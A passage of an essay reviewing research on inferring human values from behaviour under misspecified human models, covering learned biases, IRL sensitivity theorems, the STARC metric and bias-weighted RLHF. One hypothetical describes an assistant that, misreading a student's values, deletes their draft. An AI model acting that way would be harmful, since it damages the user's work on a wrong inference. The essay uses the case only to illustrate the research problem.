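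Yet people judge each other's wishes and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that people must share assumptions about what humans want and what counts as roughly rational. They call these "normative assumptions" and argue that a program needs some too, because it cannot learn them from behaviour alone.

### Building biases in, or learning them

Adding known biases to the human model, as Steinhardt and Evans did for Alice with hyperbolic discounting, is one way to supply such assumptions, but how well it works depends on the list of biases. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) describe a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline because of the planning fallacy, a common tendency to underestimate how long work will take. A program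 that modeled only hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and an assistant acting on that inference might delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

Shah and colleagues tested whether a program could learn the biases from data instead. They trained a neural network to act as the planner, which took a map and a reward function and returned a policy. The data came from 12 simulated people moving around small grids: one who planned optimally, five with a bias such as short-sightedness or overconfidence, and a noisier version of each. Since no one can separate the planner from the reward using behaviour alone, the researchers tried two extra assumptions. In one version, the program was given the true rewards in 7,000 of 8,000 tasks, learned the planner from those and inferred the remaining rewards. In the other, it was given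 no rewards but began with a network that planned optimally, then adjusted the planner and rewards together to fit the behaviour.

They scored each method by how much of the maximum possible reward an agent earned when it acted on the inferred reward function.

| Human model | Mean share of possible reward |
|---|---|
| Assumed optimal | 67.0% |
| Assumed softmax-rational | 79.7% |
| Learned, with some rewards known | 89.5% |
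| Learned, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4% |
| Learned, with neither assumption | 2.6% |

Learning the biases worked better than assuming the wrong ones, but only with an extra assumption. The method in the last row also predicted behavior well while learning the wrong values. When the simulated person was optimal, it predicted their moves in new grids better than any other method, with 72.4% accuracy against 63.6% for the version that started from an optimal planner, but an agent using its reward function earned almost nothing.

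Using a neural network itself reduced the reward recovered. For the optimal person, an exact planning calculation recovered 98.1% of the possible reward, while the network trained with some known rewards recovered 86.9%. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss was much larger than the benefit of learning biases. Their detailed results support that conclusion for the six simulated people without added noise, since the exact calculation did better for all six even though it assumed optimality. With noise, the learned planner did better in five cases out of six, and in two of them the exact calculation recovered only 8.7%. All of these results come from simulations, and the method assumes that a person has the same biases across similar tasks, which the researchers call a very strong assumption.

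### Better tests and better evidence

Steinhardt and Evans also suggest identifying the predictions most closely tied to the reward and concentrating on getting those right. In the 100-day example, counting day 100 ten times would lower the score of the "enjoys boring tasks" model to about −47, while the model with the right goal and a probability of 0.9 a day would score about −11.5. But whoever sets the weights must already know that day 100 matters. Weighting also can't help if the important day is missing from the record, like the student's exam.

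Steinhardt had proposed a broader test in the companion post: a model should predict well in many possible situations, not only in those that supplied its data. To pass, the model would have to be right about any part of a person's values that would change their behavior in at least one of these situations. This would rule out the boring-task model. Steinhardt acknowledged that it is unclear how to train a program to pass such a test, since the imagined situations usually don't happen. Shah and colleagues' experiment included a mild version of the test, with new grids that kept the rewards but moved the walls, and the program that predicted best on them had a useless reward function. Bob would still appear to value smoking after any number of such tests.

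With active learning, the program could create some of the missing situations. It could offer the person a short cut on day 50, and a single answer would do more to separate the two explanations than weeks of watching them work. This helps when several reward functions fit because there is little data, but not when different combinations of reward and planner predict the same behaviour in every possible test. An answer to a direct question is also behaviour that the program has to interpret, so if Bob says that he likes smoking, he may still be in denial.

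Steinhardt and Evans were more hopeful about choices people make after reflection. Someone who has taken time over a decision, consulted experts or tried the options first is more likely to choose in line with their values. If so, a program could learn values by predicting this one kind of behaviour, and Bob's daily smoking would count for less than what he decided after a long talk with a doctor. Christiano had made similar proposals, but turning them into practical, safe algorithms remained an open problem.

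People's considered judgements also depend on how they reach them. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment by the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky, in which people disagreed about the rational choice in a puzzle about gambles and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one answer. Even the order of survey questions can change what people say they value. A designer who relies on reflection therefore has to decide which arguments Bob should hear, and for how long, before his choice counts.

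## How much a small error in the human model matters

Steinhardt and Evans showed that a wrong human model can lead a program to badly wrong conclusions, but they did not work out how wrong the model has to be. This matters because nobody expects to build a perfect model. If a nearly correct human model always led to nearly correct values, researchers could keep refining it until the remaining error was harmless. Later theorems seem to give opposite answers, mainly because they rest on different assumptions about what information the program starts with.

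### A limit on the damage

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked whether a more accurate human model leads to a more accurate inferred reward function. They describe a reward function by one or more numbers, θ, and measure the reward error as the squared distance between the inferred and true values of θ. They measure the error in the human model with the KL divergence, which compares the model's probability for each action with the person's and is zero only when the two agree.

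Steinhardt and Evans's first theorem covers actions that vary continuously, like the angle of a steering wheel. For any recording and any human model, there is a possible person whose behaviour is as close to the model as we like, but for whom the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half the largest possible.

In their example, restated here with a dial that runs from 0 to 1, a person with θ near 0 prefers low settings and one with θ near 1 prefers high settings. The program is given a single setting, 0.9, and infers that θ is close to 1. Now suppose that people with θ below 0.001 are a billion times more likely than the softmax model predicts to choose a setting within a tiny band around 0.9, a trillionth of the dial wide. The band is so narrow that they still land in it less than once in a thousand choices, so the softmax model describes them almost perfectly. But a setting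 of exactly 0.9 is now far more probable for someone who prefers low settings, so the program infers that θ is near 1 when it is actually near 0.

Nobody is likely to behave like this, as Hong and colleagues point out, because the habit has to sit exactly where the recorded action fell. Their second theorem excludes such people by assuming that behaviour is strongly log-concave. This means that the logarithm of each action's probability, plotted against θ, curves downwards everywhere by at least some amount c. Then

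E[‖θ̃ − θ*‖²] ≤ (2/c) · D,

where θ* is the true value, θ̃ is the inferred one, and D is the divergence between the person and the human model, averaged over the situations the person gets into. The left-hand side is an average over the recordings the person might have produced. Halving D halves the limit on the squared error.

How useful the limit is depends on c. Suppose a person makes softmax choices with β = 1 between two options, and let θ be the difference in reward. If θ must lie between −2 and 2, c is about 0.105 and the limit is 19 times D. If θ can lie between −5 and 5, the limit is about 300 times D. The limit is larger for the wider range because people with strong preferences choose almost the same way every time, so their choices reveal little about how strong the preferences are.

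Log-concavity roughly means that raising the reward for chocolate never makes someone who already prefers chocolate switch to vanilla. Hong and colleagues found that even a simple navigation task can violate it.

They also worked out how D depends on short-sightedness and on false beliefs about how the world responds to actions. They represent short-sightedness with a discount factor γ, which multiplies a reward t steps away by γᵗ. For both biases, D is at most proportional to the size of the bias, but the constants of proportionality are large. With four actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.9 in the model and 0.8 in the person, the upper bound on D is 40, which is too loose to be of practical use. The bound does show that D goes to zero as the two discount factors converge.

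### Tests in grids and a landing game

Hong and colleagues then ran simulations in three small grids. The simulated person could head for a goal, whose reward the program had to infer, or stop at a waypoint worth 1. The grids contained lava to avoid, and 30% of moves went in an unintended direction. Some simulated people underestimated this risk and others cared too little about later rewards, but the program treated them all as unbiased softmax planners. The error in the inferred reward grew with the divergence, but less than proportionally.

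The pattern was the same in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft on a pad. The program had to infer the pad's horizontal position from the actions of players who misjudged the power of their thrusters or were still learning the game.

For a test with real people, the researchers recorded 10 players and trained a policy to imitate their pooled play. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had travelled far enough sideways. The researchers treated the imitation as the true human policy. They then started with a human model that played almost optimally and mixed in more and more of the imitation. The error in the inferred reward fell as the model became more accurate, and no small modelling error produced a terrible inference.

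This was a favourable test because the unknown was a single number with an obvious true value, and every change moved the human model directly towards the correct one. A researcher who adds a bias to a model of real people can't be sure it is the right bias.

### Which errors the softmax model tolerates

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, look for guarantees that hold for every reward function. They suppose the program knows the person's whole policy and finds a reward function that would produce it under the assumed human model. The model is robust to an error if every reward function the program might find is equivalent to the true one. Their weaker standard of equivalence requires the two functions to have the same best policies, and their stronger standard requires them to rank all policies in the same order.

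A model that assumes optimal behaviour is not robust to any error by either standard. The softmax model does better. By the weaker standard, it tolerates anyone who takes every action sometimes and the best action most often, such as a person who chooses correctly 90% of the time and otherwise picks at random. By the stronger standard, it tolerates only a wrong noise level. Since rescaling the rewards can offset a change in β, a program with the wrong β still ranks policies correctly. (This needs the whole policy. With one recorded action, as at the amber light, β does change the conclusion.)

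Neither standard is met if the discount factor or the transition function is wrong. Skalse and Abate presumed that a nearly correct discount factor would still give a similar reward function, but left that case for later work.

### A nearly correct discount factor

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* uses a metric called STARC to measure how far apart two reward functions are, based on how they rank policies. STARC first removes differences that cannot affect the ranking, such as a bonus that the agent receives whatever it does. Then it scales both functions to the same size and takes half the distance between them. The result is 0 if the two functions rank all policies identically and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. Almost all pairs are close to 0.5, where the rankings are roughly unrelated. If the distance is small, an agent that optimises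 one function can lose only a little reward as measured by the other.

By this measure, any error in the discount factor or the transition function, however small, may lead the program to infer a reward function at a distance of 0.5 or more from the true one.

In an example adapted from Steinhardt and Evans, a student can study this week or relax, and relaxing is worth 0. Studying has a reward of −89 now and leads to a good mark worth 100 next week. The student's discount factor is 0.9, so studying is worth −89 + 0.9 × 100 = 1, and the student usually studies. A program that infers the rewards from this behaviour but assumes a discount factor of 0.88 has to find rewards that make studying worth 1 at that factor. One solution is that the student enjoys studying, at +89, and dreads the mark, at −100, since 89 − 0.88 × 100 = 1. These rewards fit the student's behaviour perfectly, but both signs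 are wrong. An assistant that used them with the student's real discount factor would value studying at −1 and advise against it.

The reversal can still happen when the factors are closer, but it requires larger rewards. With factors of 0.9 and 0.899, the cost would have to be 1,799 and the mark 2,000 for studying still to be worth 1.

The example for the transition function uses a grid with a slippery floor. Someone who tries to step right is equally likely to move straight right, up and right, or down and right, and the other directions work similarly. Suppose one reward function gives 1 for any move to the right, including diagonals, and −1 for any move to the left. Another gives −1 for a straight move right and 2 for each right-hand diagonal, with the signs reversed on the left. On the slippery floor, trying to step right earns 1 on average under both functions, so they produce the same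 behaviour. On a dry floor, where people move in the direction they intend, the first function still rewards going right, but the second rewards going left.

### Why the theorems disagree

Hong and colleagues proved that the harm from a wrong discount factor shrinks with the error, while Skalse and Abate proved that even a tiny error can reverse the inferred values. Both results are correct. Hong and colleagues' theorem assumes that exactly one reward function fits the behaviour best, but in the student's case infinitely many do, because two unknown rewards affect a single choice. The grids and the landing game had only one unknown number, so no two unknowns could offset each other.

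*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* argues that this assumption is false in most real cases. It also calls strong log-concavity "rather opaque" and objects to the squared distance. Suppose a person values tea 0.01 more than coffee. With β = 1, they choose tea 50.25% of the time, and they would choose it 49.75% of the time if the preference were reversed. The squared distance between the two preferences is only 0.0004, but the STARC distance is 1, the maximum. This is why no human model in which behaviour varies smoothly with the rewards, including the softmax model, is robust to small changes in the observed policy.

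The objection is weaker for tea and coffee than in general. Serving the wrong drink lowers this person's reward by only 0.01, so the squared distance reflects the harm quite well. STARC measures the loss as a share of the largest possible loss, which is more useful when someone multiplies the rewards by a large number or an AI system applies the same preference a billion times.

Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their analysis covers the worst case, where a single bad pair of reward functions is enough to remove the guarantee. A program with sensible prior assumptions might never choose the bad reward function. If those assumptions favoured small rewards in the student's case, the program would infer about 0.56 for studying and 0.50 for the mark. At the student's real discount factor, these rewards still favour studying, so the assistant would give the right advice. It would still wrongly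 infer that the student enjoys studying, the same mistake as in the essay's example of the 99 boring days.

Restricting the possible reward functions can also restore the guarantee. For instance, if only one event can have a reward, two rewards can't cancel out. But the restricted set has to include the true reward function, and a designer may not know whether it does. Skalse and Abate leave open whether their result on discount factors extends to hyperbolic discounting, the bias that Steinhardt and Evans gave Alice.

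### Biases that reveal more than rationality does

In simulations, a roughly correct model of a bias is usually much better than none. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with eight kinds of irrationality, including optimism, short-sightedness and loss aversion. In their first experiment, a program used these people's behavior in 20 randomly generated environments to try to identify the true reward function among 64 candidates. When the program had an exact model of the person's bias, seven of the eight kinds allowed better inference than perfect rationality did, at least at some strengths and with enough data, and optimism helped most.

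Rational people with different values often do the same thing. In a driving example, a far-sighted driver stays in lane whether or not they care much about speed. A short-sighted driver starts to pass on the right if they care about speed and stays in lane if they don't, so the mistake of starting to pass shows that they care about speed.

The benefit depends on the program modelling the bias. When it treated systematically biased people as merely noisy, it sometimes did worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its prior, which gave each candidate a probability of 1/64. It still did better with the right type of bias at the wrong strength than when it assumed noise. Chan and colleagues used simulated people because nobody can check an inferred reward function against a real person's true one, so their results don't show how often a researcher would identify the right type of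 bias.

A more recent theorem covers imperfect people without modelling their biases. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let the program choose the environments in which an expert demonstrates a task, a form of the active learning that Steinhardt and Evans suggested. Varying the environment can remove ambiguities like the student's. In the environments available for demonstrations, the error falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of rounds, but in other environments some error may remain after any number of rounds. If the expert does not behave as the program assumes, these guarantees still hold with an added error proportional to how far the expert falls short of optimal. This added error should be small for a skilled robot operator but could be large for Alice, who leaves a worthwhile task until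 the last day.

### Biased judgements in RLHF

RLHF relies on a human model too. The usual one says that a rater prefers answer 1 to answer 2 with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−β(r₁ − r₂))),

where r₁ and r₂ are the rewards of the two answers. This is the softmax formula for two options, and developers normally fix β for all raters and all questions. It treats mistakes as random, but many are systematic. In a well-known experiment, people read about Linda, a politically active philosophy graduate, and most judged her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. That is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

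Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, gave each comparison its own β. A language model judge estimates the probability D that the rater's chosen answer reflects a cognitive bias, and the method sets β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(t − D))), where t is a threshold and k controls how sharply β falls as D passes t. With k = 10 and t = 0.5, for example, a choice with D = 0.1 gets a β of 0.98 and one with D = 0.9 gets 0.02, so the reward model learns very little from the second choice.

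The researchers tested this on questions designed to trigger 29 kinds of bias. They simulated the raters, who by default preferred the biased answer three times as often as the correct one. They trained a reward model on these preferences, used it to fine-tune a small language model, Mistral-7B, and measured how often Mistral-7B answered correctly. Before fine-tuning, it did so 42.4% of the time.

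| Biased choices per correct choice | Correct answers, β fixed at 1 | Correct answers, β adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

Fixed β values of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 did no better than 1. This agrees with Skalse and Abate's result on noise levels, since changing a single β cannot reverse a ranking that most raters got wrong, though adjusting β for each comparison can. If there are three biased choices for every correct one, the correct answer ranks higher once the β for correct choices is more than three times the β for biased ones.

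The method's benefit depended on how reliably the judge detected each bias. Compared with a fixed β, accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points for the 21 kinds of bias that the judge detected more than 85% of the time, but by at most one point for the four kinds it detected less than 55% of the time, which is close to chance. On a second, much smaller set of questions, the adjusted model also far outperformed the models with a fixed β, but its lead over the original model was not statistically significant with only 21 test questions.

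These questions also have correct answers, so it was possible to select a good threshold and check the result. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model overrule people's stated preferences risks paternalism. They defend the practice by saying they do it only where long-running psychological experiments have found people to be less rational. That defence covers Linda's job but is weaker for Bob's cigarettes, where the judge would have to decide whether his choice is a bias or a preference without a correct answer to check against.

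### Sceptics and optimists

Little of this later work cites the essay. Freedman and colleagues cite it in their study of choice sets, but Hong and colleagues, Horter and colleagues, and Skalse and Abate, in both their 2023 paper and its sequel on sensitivity, do not. Several of these papers cite other research by Evans or the experiment by Shah and colleagues on learning biases, so they belong to the same line of work, but their references give no evidence that the essay prompted them.

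The sceptical case has become more precise since 2017. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) argue that a full account of how preferences lead to behaviour would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science and psychology, so some misspecification will always remain. If slight errors in the human model can cause large errors in the inferred values, they write, the problem may be "practically insurmountable". They advise researchers to use IRL cautiously rather than abandon it, to inspect the reward functions it produces, to combine it with other evidence, and to build agents that allow for possible errors in their reward function.

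In every experiment described here, a more accurate human model led to better inferences, which supports the view that better models will suffice. Hong and colleagues call their overall message optimistic, and Horter and colleagues conclude that coping with human inconsistency does not require a perfect model of cognition. However, none of these experiments gave a powerful agent a slightly wrong reward function and let it act in an unfamiliar world. Hong and colleagues concede that some environments would amplify small differences between the learned and true reward functions. For this reason, they give a limit on the error in the learned rewards but not on how badly an agent might behave when pursuing them.
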